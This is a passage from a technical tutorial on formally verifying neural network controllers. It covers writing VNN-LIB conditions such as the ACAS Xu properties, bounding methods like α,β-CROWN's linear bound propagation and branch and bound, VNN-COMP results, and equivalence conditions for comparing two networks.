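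The same test reveals a mix-up between lowest and highest scores. MathWorks multiplies the last layer of each ACAS Xu network by −1, so the system advises the option with the highest score, and φ3 becomes "the score for clear of conflict is not the highest". Verifying these networks against the original wording, "not the lowest", proves only that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option, and the system may still advise it.

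The writer of a condition must also decide how to treat ties. φ5 requires "strong right" to have the minimal score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A network that gives all five advisories the same score satisfies this wording, but the system might then choose "clear of conflict" because it comes first in the list. It is safer to count a tie as a violation, by writing ≤ instead of < in the query when comparing another score with that of "strong right".

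Finally, a region can be correct but too small to support the claim based on it. P satisfies the lane condition for all |x| ≤ 0.6, and the violations all lie in the last 40 centimetres on each side. The region of φ3 makes up about one forty-millionth of the full input range, which φ7 covers. It also includes only half of the nearly head-on headings. A relative heading of 3.13 is inside, but −3.13, just over one degree away, is outside.

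### The complaint about specifications, and a reply

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on verification algorithms and neglected the languages for stating conditions. Their criticism concerns version 1.0, in which users had to negate each condition by hand. For a small image classifier, the one-line robustness formula became a file of a couple of thousand lines because each input needed its own limits. They also describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities engineers think in, such as speeds and switch positions, and the plain numbers a network receives. For example, an input that means "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1 can usually take any value from 0 to 1 in the query, so a counterexample may contain a meaningless 0.97.

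φ4 shows how hard it is to keep a condition consistent over time. It concerns an intruder directly ahead that is moving away more slowly than the ownship. Katz and colleagues give the intruder's speed as 700 to 800 feet per second, while MathWorks lists 0 to 400. Both ranges fit the description in words, but they don't overlap, so a proof for one covers no case in the other.

Version 2.0 adds the missing grammar and semantics, but its queries still describe counterexamples in terms of the network's own inputs. Higher-level languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle let engineers write the condition closer to how they would state it in mathematics. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey) describes how Vehicle translates these conditions. The engineer writes the condition with "for all", and the compiler negates it. The engineer can also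 state limits in physical units and include the rescaling as a formula. For the retrained lane controller, the compiler would solve X = x/10 for x and replace x with 10X throughout. The compiler turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second, and for robustness conditions the compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

The compiler works only if it can solve the rescaling formula for the physical quantity, and it rejects conditions that mix "for all" with "there exists", such as "for every distance there is a speed at which the network advises a turn". It also cannot determine which speeds φ4 was meant to cover.

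To make maintenance easier, the Vehicle documentation recommends keeping a specification independent of any particular network and supplying the ONNX file only at compile time. An engineer can then check a retrained network against the same specification. If retraining changed the rescaling, the engineer must also update the rescaling formula in the specification.

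## Checking one network

To prove the lane condition, |N(x) + x| ≤ 0.6 for all |x| ≤ 1, a checker must bound N(x) + x over the whole interval. Most current checkers first search for a counterexample, then compute a quick-to-compute bound, and do more computation only where that bound is too loose.

### Searching for a counterexample

α,β-CROWN, the checker that won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, starts with projected gradient descent. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain, this method takes a large batch of inputs and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that brings it closer to a violation. Any input that leaves the region goes back to the nearest point inside. For the unsafe controller P, |P(x) + x| grows with the distance from the centre, so the search ends at a violation at x = 1 or x = −1. For N it finds nothing.

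Finding violations is usually easier than proving that there are none. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in VNN-COMP 2026, combines this search with linear bounds and never splits a problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues report that in the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

### Interval arithmetic

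The cheapest bound gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit, starting from the input region and moving forward one layer at a time. For the lane controller:

1. The inputs to the two ReLUs, x and −x, both lie in [−1, 1].
2. Both ReLU outputs therefore lie in [0, 1].
3. N(x) is the second output minus the first, so it lies in [−1, 1].
4. Adding x, which also lies in [−1, 1], gives [−2, 2].

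The condition requires [−0.6, 0.6], so the attempt fails, although the true value is always 0. The cause is the same as in the earlier x − x example, and in a deep network this kind of loss tends to grow from layer to layer.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and equals 0. A ReLU of either kind is called stable, and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable and satisfies

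αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α that the tool can adjust.

Both ReLUs in the lane controller are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. With α = 0.5, the lines are

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5,

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

N subtracts the first ReLU and adds the second. An upper bound on N therefore uses the lower line of the first and the upper line of the second, which gives −0.5x − 0.5x + 0.5 = −x + 0.5. The opposite choice gives the lower bound, so

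−x − 0.5 ≤ N(x) ≤ −x + 0.5.

Adding x cancels the −x on both sides. N(x) + x therefore lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which proves the condition.

For a network with more layers, the tool works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative.
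3. The result is linear in the inputs of those ReLUs. Write these inputs in terms of the previous layer's ReLUs, and collect the weights.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

To draw the lines, the tool needs l and u for every unstable ReLU. It can get them by starting from the first layer and running the same procedure on each ReLU's input instead of the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training, according to Li and colleagues, and graphics processors (GPUs) can run many passes at once.

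The same procedure works for any operation that a tool can enclose between linear functions. α,β-CROWN supports sigmoid, tanh, sine, division and many others. Where the sine curve bends downwards, for example, any chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, one lower bound is bx + ay − ab, because (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative. An engineer can therefore bound expressions that combine a network with other equations, including those of a plant.

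### What α optimises

The choice α = 0.5 was not an accident. For a general α, the upper bound on N(x) + x is

(0.5 − α)x + 0.5,

and its largest value on [−1, 1] is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. With α = 0 or α = 1 that is 1, which is better than the 2 from intervals but still too large. Only values between 0.4 and 0.6 prove the limit of 0.6.

In a real network, every unstable ReLU has its own α, and the best value of one depends on the others. α,β-CROWN adjusts them together by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so if the optimiser misses the best values, the bound is still correct and is only looser.

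Even the best α gives a bound of 0.5 here, so the checker has to divide the problem to prove the tighter limit |N(x) + x| ≤ 0.1.

### Splitting the inputs

Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounds each separately. It keeps splitting cases whose bounds are too loose until no undecided cases remain. The simplest way to split is to cut the input region. If the tool cuts [−1, 1] at 0, both ReLUs become stable on each side. For x ≥ 0 the first ReLU equals x and the second equals 0, while for x ≤ 0 the first equals 0 and the second equals −x. On both sides the bound gives N(x) = −x exactly, and the limit of 0.1 holds.

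It helped that the midpoint of the region was also the point where both ReLUs switch. On a piece from −a to b, with a and b positive, the best linear bound on |N(x) + x| is ab/(a + b). If the region were [−1, 2], repeated halving would produce the following pieces around 0:

| Piece containing 0 | Bound on \|N(x) + x\| |
|---|---|
| [−1, 2] | 0.667 |
| [−1, 0.5] | 0.333 |
| [−0.25, 0.5] | 0.167 |
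| [−0.25, 0.125] | 0.083 |

Three cuts are enough for a limit of 0.1. N also satisfies a limit of exactly 0, but the halving would never end, because no cut falls on the point 0, so some piece always contains it in its interior. A condition that holds by a wide margin is much easier to prove this way than one that barely holds.

With several inputs, the tool must also choose which one to cut. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The first cuts the input with the widest range. The second multiplies each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the input with the largest product, because that input contributes most to the looseness they want to remove. They usually prefer the second rule, though it does not always help.

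Splitting also makes it easier to prove conditions with alternatives. The ACAS Xu property φ3 requires some other advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict". Perhaps no single advisory does so throughout a large region, but after a split, the tool can prove that "weak left" scores lower on one piece and "strong right" on another.

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as regions, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. The cruise-control condition from the previous section applies only when the gap d is at most 10 + 1.4v, which is not a box. The engineer can enclose this region in a box and ask the tool to prove that, at every point, either d > 10 + 1.4v or the car brakes hard enough.

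### Splitting neurons, and what β optimises

Cutting each of ACAS Xu's five inputs in two gives 32 pieces, but doing the same for a small colour image with 3,072 values would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For networks with this many inputs, checkers usually split on the sign of the value entering a ReLU instead. The ReLU is active in one case and inactive in the other, and linear in both. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so this splitting must eventually end.

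The bound also has to take the assumption behind each case into account, and β does this. Suppose the tool assumes that the first lane ReLU is active, so x ≥ 0, but keeps the old lines for the second. Then

N(x) + x = −x + ReLU(−x) + x = ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x.

The largest value of this bound on [−1, 1] is 1, at x = −1. But x = −1 does not belong to this case. The tool can add a term βx with β ≥ 0. Within the case, x is never negative, so the new term can only raise the upper bound, which therefore remains valid:

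N(x) + x ≤ 0.5 + (β − 0.5)x.

With β = 0.5, the largest value falls from 1 to 0.5. Splitting the second ReLU as well makes the bound exact. In such a small network, the tool could also recompute the limits of −x after the first split and finish immediately. In a large network, each split adds its own β, and α,β-CROWN improves all the αs and βs together. As with α, a poorly chosen β loosens the bound but keeps it sound.

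Developers are still looking for ways to reduce the number of cases. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of a case where no counterexample can lie. Its developers report that it more than halved both the problem size and the running time on stability conditions for neural controllers.

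### Exact encodings

An exact encoding describes the network without approximation and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming, in which some variables can take only whole values, represents an unstable ReLU y = ReLU(z) by four inequalities and a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the inequalities force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. The lane controller needs two binary variables like a. The solver can then show that the largest and smallest values of N(x) + x are both 0, so it proves any limit, including 0.

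This approach is closely related to linear bound propagation. Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, and the largest y this allows lies on the upper line from linear bound propagation. They then branch on a, which is equivalent to splitting the neuron. Tight values of l and u make the problem much easier to solve, so α,β-CROWN first computes them with optimised linear bounds. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

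Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search over logical cases with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex, an SMT algorithm by Katz and colleagues, allows violations of the ReLU equations at first, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, adds clause learning. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible, it records the conflict and avoids that combination elsewhere. It combines SMT with approximate bounds, which it uses to detect these conflicts.

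Li and colleagues, who develop a rival tool, argue that SMT and mixed-integer solvers scale poorly because these solvers make little use of GPUs. But the competition results support their argument. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best performers in 2026 were again tools that run linear bound propagation and branch and bound on GPUs.

### What the tools can handle

The VNN-COMP organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Tools earn no extra points for finishing faster within the time limit. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others receive a proportional score, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

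In 2025, the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. In 2026, there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points out of 2,400, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. The newcomer Vibecheck came a close second with 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

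The following results from Ladner and colleagues show how many problems each of these tools solved on four control benchmarks and on the largest network:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
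| cersyve (safety certificates) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU (quadrotor stability) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

ACAS Xu is no longer difficult to verify. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 problems, where the property always holds.

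The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. LSNC-ReLU has by far the smallest network in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true conditions. PyRAT solved eight problems, all by finding counterexamples. The benchmark's conditions combine a controller, a model of the quadrotor and a function that measures progress towards the resting point, and they must hold throughout a ring-shaped set of states. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and trained its controller with their own technique, which may have given their tool an advantage, but Vibecheck also solved all 80 problems.

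The result on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, is also limited in generality because some of its conditions allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems on much smaller image classifiers, where the organisers had chosen the problems partly for their difficulty.

A new benchmark on adaptive cruise control is available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 problems in the benchmark, but at least one of its answers conflicts with those of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

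### Choosing a method

The number of inputs matters most. Two of the simpler tools in the 2026 competition show why. Agate combines plain intervals with input splitting, while SuperSimple uses optimised linear bounds without any splitting. Their proofs on three benchmarks were as follows:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Conditions that hold | Agate's proofs | SuperSimple's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
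| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 418 | 162 | 161 |
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | about 4,000 | 121 | 0 | 120 |

With five inputs, crude bounds on many small pieces of the input region worked better than good bounds on the whole region. With thousands of inputs, Agate proved nothing, and the tool with good bounds hardly needed splitting. Agate is unfinished, which may partly explain its result, but the pattern is consistent with the fact that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Most controllers that receive a handful of measurements have few enough inputs for splitting to work well.

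For networks with many inputs, the difficulty of a proof depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same condition harder to prove. The lane controller N is a small example. It computes −x, which a single weight could do without any ReLU, but because N has two unstable ReLUs, neither intervals nor unsplit linear bounds could prove the condition at a limit of 0.1.

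| Problem | Method to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few inputs, any network size | Linear bounds with input splitting | Small pieces quickly make most ReLUs stable |
| Many inputs, ReLU network | Linear bounds with neuron splitting | The number of cases does not depend on the number of inputs |
| Small ReLU network, very tight limit | Mixed-integer programming or SMT | The encoding is exact, so no margin is necessary |
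| Sigmoid, tanh or other smooth functions | Linear bounds, with input splitting if there are few inputs | The four inequalities above apply only to ReLUs |
| Very large network, condition with a wide margin | Linear bounds alone | Splitting may be unaffordable and unnecessary |

It can also help to try a second tool. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, found that the best checkers strongly complemented one another. In the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other did not. The case for a second tool is weaker now, because in 2026 α,β-CROWN had the best or joint-best score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Engineers can now run α,β-CROWN from MATLAB, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows.

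### What to do with the answer

If the tool verifies N, it is worth running the same query on P, a network that ought to fail, to check that the tool finds a counterexample. If it verifies P too, either the query or the tool is wrong. Even the leading competition tools occasionally give wrong answers. The engineer can then tighten the limit to see how much margin N has. A network that still passes at a limit of 0.1 can tolerate more change later than one that passes only at 0.6.

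If the tool returns a counterexample, the first step is to run the deployed network on that input. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the condition on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Such a network is so close to the limit that the engineer should retrain it or reconsider the limit. If the violation is clear, the engineer then needs to find out whether the input can occur in operation. If it can, the network needs to change. To show how far the problem extends, NNV's exact mode can construct the complete set of violating inputs, whereas other tools return a single point.

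An answer of "unknown" is not evidence for or against the condition. Linear bounds with α = 0.5 only show that P(x) + x lies between −0.95 and 0.95, so a tool that doesn't also search for counterexamples would answer "unknown" for P at a limit of 0.6. Intervals give the same answer for N, although N satisfies the condition and P does not. An "unknown" can be resolved by trying stronger methods, first optimised slopes, then splitting, and then an exact encoding if the network is small enough.

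A timeout means that the method could have settled the question but ran out of time. α,β-CROWN also reports this as "unknown", so the engineer may need the log to identify a timeout. More time sometimes helps, but often not much. While preparing one benchmark for the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 image-robustness problems, and 2,994 remained unsolved. For one task, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

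Dividing the region by hand and checking the parts separately is often more useful. The tool may prove most parts within seconds, and the engineer can then focus on the rest, where a longer run, a looser limit or a retrained network may be enough.

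## Writing a condition for two networks

Engineers often change a network after verifying it. Quantisation stores its weights as low-precision numbers, pruning removes neurons or weights that contribute little, and retraining adjusts the weights using new data. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A network can also replace a lookup table, as in ACAS Xu, or an optimising controller, which computes each command by solving an optimisation problem. Some systems run two redundant controllers and switch to a backup if their commands disagree.

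In all these cases, the engineer wants to prove that two controllers agree. What "agree" should mean depends on how the system uses the outputs:

| Occasion | Agreement that usually fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting or restructuring a network | Exact equality | Any real difference is a mistake |
| Quantizing, pruning or distilling a network that outputs a command | Outputs within a tolerance ε | The plant responds to the size of the command |
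| Doing the same to a network that selects an option | Same top-ranked output, at least where the original is confident | Only the selected option reaches the plant |
| Retraining to correct a fault | Either of the previous two, but only away from the fault | The network has to change where it was wrong |
| Running redundant channels | Outputs within the switching threshold, for slightly different inputs | Each channel may have its own sensors |
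| Replacing a table of scores | Same top-ranked output | The scores matter only through their ranking |
| Replacing an optimising controller | Outputs within a tolerance ε | The output is a command |

A checker also needs a formula for the reference. If the system always uses the nearest table entry, the reference is constant around each entry, and the comparison becomes one single-network condition per entry. An optimising controller is harder to write as a formula, so it may be easier to check the network's output against the controller's constraints. In ml4acopf, a VNN-COMP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network predicts the best settings for a power grid. The condition limits how far the prediction may violate the optimiser's constraints, such as the maximum power flow on a line. A proof of this condition shows that the settings nearly satisfy the constraints, but they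 could still be far from the best ones.

### Exact equality

The strictest notion is

for all x ∈ X: N(x) = M(x).

It suits two versions of a network that should compute the same function, such as the lane controller N and a network with a single weight of −1, but it is too strict for almost all compressed networks.

Exact equality can also be too weak. Suppose two redundant channels run identical copies of a network that outputs a command of 1 when the vehicle is half a centimetre left of the centre and −1 when it is half a centimetre right. The copies give equal outputs whenever they receive the same input, but if one channel's sensor reads half a centimetre left and the other's reads half a centimetre right, the commands differ by 2.

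The definition by Leofante and colleagues compares the networks only at inputs where both outputs satisfy a given postcondition. If the postcondition limits commands to a size of 1, and the new network outputs 5 where the old one outputs 0.5, the definition does not count this as a disagreement. The engineer therefore has to prove separately that the outputs stay within the limit.

### Outputs within a tolerance

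Two networks are ε-equivalent on X if

for all x ∈ X: ‖N(x) − M(x)‖ ≤ ε.

With several outputs, the norm is often the largest difference in any one output. The tolerance depends on the region. For the lane controllers, |N(x) − M(x)| = 0.1|x|, so N and M are ε-equivalent with ε = 0.1 for |x| ≤ 1, but only with ε = 1 for |x| ≤ 10. *Revisiting Differential Verification* points out that the tool NeuroDiff checks only one chosen output, usually the top-ranked one, so its proofs establish a weaker property than the definition above.

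The same paper's experiments suggest that the condition is demanding. They compare ACAS Xu networks with versions that have had 5 to 30% of their nodes pruned, using ε = 0.05. The paper's tool proved the condition in 150 of 306 comparisons and found counterexamples in 153, even though the test set excluded cases that already failed at the midpoint of the region.

ε-equivalence is too weak when small errors matter more in some places than in others. At x = 0.05, N commands −0.05. A replacement that commands +0.05 is within 0.1 of N, but it steers away from the centre. A relative tolerance, |N(x) − M(x)| ≤ 0.1|x|, rules this out. How small the tolerance must be for the vehicle to stay in its lane depends on the plant.

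The condition can also be too strict, because a single bad input violates it. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) argues that it therefore rejects good compressed networks, and that it does not distinguish a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. The paper proposes ε-γ similarity, which requires the two networks' outputs to be within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the region's volume.

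This is useful for comparing candidates but risky as a safety condition, because the inputs that matter most can occupy a small share of the volume. For example, the region of the ACAS Xu property φ3, where the intruder is straight ahead at very close range, is so small that a compressed network could be wrong everywhere in it and still pass with γ = 0.999999.

### The same top-ranked output

For a network that selects an option, let best(N(x)) be the option that wins, which has the lowest score in ACAS Xu and the highest in most classifiers. Two networks are top-1 equivalent if

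for all x ∈ X: best(N(x)) = best(M(x)).

*CEG4N* (2022), a method for quantizing networks, uses this as the condition that the quantized network must satisfy. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* recommends ε-equivalence for numerical outputs and top-1 equivalence for classification, and calls the latter more relaxed. In fact, neither condition implies the other, as these invented scores show (the lowest wins):

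| Network | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.00 | 1.02 | Clear of conflict |
| Replacement A | 1.03 | 0.99 | Weak left |
| Replacement B | 101 | 105 | Clear of conflict |

A's advisory differs from the reference's even though its scores are within 0.03, while B's advisory is the same even though its scores are off by at least 100. *Revisiting Differential Verification* found such mismatches in practice when it checked pruned networks that recognise handwritten digits against both conditions.

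Under ε-equivalence, each score changes by at most ε, so the best option's lead over any other shrinks by at most 2ε. If the reference network's best option leads every other option by more than 2ε, the replacement must choose it too.

Top-1 equivalence is usually too strict for large regions. Where the reference switches from one advisory to another, its two best scores are tied, and the formal definition requires the replacement to rank both first as well. So the two networks would have to switch at exactly the same inputs, but pruning almost always moves the switching points slightly. The condition also treats every disagreement alike, although confusing "weak left" with "strong left" is usually less serious than confusing left with right. An engineer can instead list the permitted pairs of advisories.

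But the condition is too weak if the margin matters. Both networks may output "weak left", the reference by a wide margin and the replacement by a tiny one. A small sensor error would then change the replacement's advisory but not the reference's.

### Agreement where the reference is confident

To get a condition that can hold on large regions, *Revisiting Differential Verification* exempts inputs where the reference is unsure. It measures confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, …, zₙ (highest wins) into positive numbers that add up to 1:

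confidence in option i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

For a threshold τ of at least 1/2, the condition is

for all x ∈ X where N's confidence in its best option is at least τ: best(N(x)) = best(M(x)).

The paper writes δ for τ and calls this δ-top-1 equivalence. VNN-LIB has no exponentials, but a linear condition can replace the one on confidence. If the confidence is at least τ, the best option leads every other by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. Requiring agreement wherever the lead is that large covers all the confident inputs and some others. With five options, a lead of 2.2 is possible at a confidence of only 69%. A proof therefore establishes the original condition, but a counterexample may have a confidence below τ and so not violate that condition.

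The condition is weak if τ is very close to 1, because few inputs then qualify. For three networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, the paper's tool and α,β-CROWN could both prove agreement only at τ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. Even a moderate threshold may exempt the most difficult encounters, where a wrong advisory could do the most harm. If the reference network is overconfident, almost every input qualifies and the condition becomes nearly as strict as top-1 equivalence.

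Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. With two options, a lead of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises it to 99% without changing any decision. For scores that represent costs, as in ACAS Xu, setting a minimum lead directly makes more sense.

### Two runs of one network

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) points out a symmetry between equivalence, which compares the outputs of two networks on the same input, and global robustness, which compares the outputs of one network on two different inputs.

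Monotonicity also compares two runs of one network. In the earlier cruise-control example, with the gap d and the speed v as inputs, stronger braking means a lower output. The requirement that a closer obstacle never yields weaker braking becomes

for all (d, v), (d′, v) ∈ X with d′ ≤ d: N(d′, v) ≤ N(d, v).

The speed must be the same in both runs, because a car that is closer but slower may rightly brake less. Monotonicity can be too strict, because a dip in braking too small to affect the car still violates it. Adding a small slack to the right-hand side would permit such dips. Monotonicity is also too weak to ensure safe braking, since a controller that never brakes satisfies it. The Collins RUL benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a local version of monotonicity for a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component. This version fixes one of the two inputs at a recorded measurement,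 so only one run is unknown and the condition becomes a single-network condition.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define (ε, δ)-global robustness for one output as

for all x, y ∈ X with ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε: |N(x) − N(y)| ≤ δ.

Here ε limits the change in the input and δ the change in the output, whereas in ε-equivalence ε limits the output. Local robustness fixes x at a chosen point. This suits a set of test images, but a controller moves through a continuous range of states, and nobody can say in advance which ones it will visit. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should never lead to drastically different commands. Covering the range with many local proofs soon becomes impractical, because five inputs with 100 steps along each give 10 billion points.

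As with local robustness, a robust network can still be wrong. If two lane positions differ by 5 centimetres, N's commands differ by 0.05, while the unsafe controller P's commands differ by only 0.005. P is ten times as robust because it barely responds to its input.

A network that selects an option can't make the same choice for every pair of nearby inputs, because two inputs on either side of a switching point can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues compare two weaker conditions. The asymmetric condition requires the same choice whenever the network is confident at one of the two inputs, and the symmetric condition requires it only when the network is confident at both. In their example, two options have scores x and 0. The network chooses the first option for positive x, and its confidence exceeds the 75% threshold when |x| is above about 1.1. If inputs count as nearby when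 they are within ε = 1.5 of each other, the symmetric condition holds, because confident inputs with different choices are at least about 2.2 apart. The asymmetric condition fails, because the network is confident at 1.1 but chooses the other option at −0.4.

The symmetric version makes sense if something else takes over when confidence is low. Athavale and colleagues suggest manual inspection, but a controller that has to act within a tenth of a second would need an automatic fallback.

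### Several networks in one VNN-LIB query

In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the query that checks N against M declares both networks (again without the line that gives the version number):

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network M
  (isomorphic-to N)
  (declare-input  V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
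(assert (== V[0] X[0]))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] W[0]) 0.11)
            (< (- Y[0] W[0]) -0.11)))
```

The third assertion gives both networks the same input. Without it, the checker could compare N at 1 with M at −1 and report a meaningless counterexample. The tolerance is 0.11 instead of 0.1 because a 32-bit file stores M's weight of 0.9 as a slightly smaller number, which makes the difference at x = 1 slightly more than 0.1.

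The marker `isomorphic-to` states that the two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, as after retraining or quantization. The marker `equal-to` states that both declarations refer to the same model file, which is what monotonicity and global robustness need. For the cruise controller, with the gap first and the speed second, the monotonicity query is:

```
(declare-network N
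  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network N2
  (equal-to N)
  (declare-input  V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (>= V[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (<= X[0] 100.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 40.0))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (> W[0] Y[0]))
```

Both markers describe the files, and the checker does not have to prove them. Roy and colleagues explain that the markers let a checker reuse what it deduces about one network for the other. The markers are optional, so an engineer can omit them when comparing networks with different structures, such as a teacher and its student.

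`isomorphic-to` allows the two networks to use different number types, but comparison and subtraction require the types to match. If a quantized network outputs integers and the other network outputs 32-bit floating-point numbers, the query cannot subtract one output from the other. The quantized network's file then has to convert its inputs and outputs to the other network's types.

Not every checker supports such queries. Daggitt says that version 2.0 defines subsets of the language for checkers to support and a standard command for reporting their capabilities. The two ACAS Xu benchmarks of this kind in VNN-COMP 2026 contain 50 problems each.

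### The earlier practice of merging

Version 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so engineers merged the two networks into one file. For ε-equivalence, the merged network runs both originals on the same input and outputs the difference between their results, so the condition becomes a limit on that difference. This still works with any checker that can handle the merged network's layers.

Roy and colleagues object to merging for two reasons. It prevents the checker from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and the merged file is not what runs in the finished system, so the proof is about a different object. For example, a faulty script might copy N's weights into both halves. The difference would then be 0 everywhere, and the checker would verify any tolerance, whatever M does. Anyone who merges networks should run the merged file and the two originals on sample inputs and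 compare the results.

### When the reference is wrong

Requiring a network to agree with a reference cannot make it better than the reference, however agreement is defined. Suppose P is already in service and the engineer requires any replacement to stay within 0.1 of it. At x = 1, the replacement must command between −0.2 and 0, which leaves the vehicle 1.0 to 1.2 metres from the centre. The safe controller N fails the condition because it differs from P by 0.9.

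The same problem arises when engineers retrain a network to correct a fault, as Katz and colleagues planned to do after φ8 failed. A successfully retrained network must disagree with the old one on the inputs where the old one was wrong. Engineers can divide the region and prove that the two networks agree where the old one was right, and that the new one satisfies a single-network condition elsewhere.

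Two redundant networks that learned from the same flawed table may give the same bad advice, and because they agree, the system will not switch to its backup. *Revisiting Differential Verification* explicitly assumes that the reference and its confidence are trustworthy. That assumption needs separate evidence, such as a closed-loop proof for the reference.

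## Checking two networks

To prove that M can replace N in the lane vehicle, a checker must bound N(x) − M(x) for all |x| ≤ 1. The true difference never exceeds 0.1. Bounding each network separately and subtracting gives a bound of 1.9, because N(x) lies in [−1, 1] and M(x) in [−0.9, 0.9]. This bound is nineteen times too large even though both ranges are exact, since a difference of 1.9 would require N to receive −1 while M receives 1.

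Linear bounds keep track of x and do better. N(x) lies within 0.5 of −x, and the same steps show that M(x) lies within 0.45 of −0.9x. Subtracting gives

−0.1x − 0.95 ≤ N(x) − M(x) ≤ −0.1x + 0.95,

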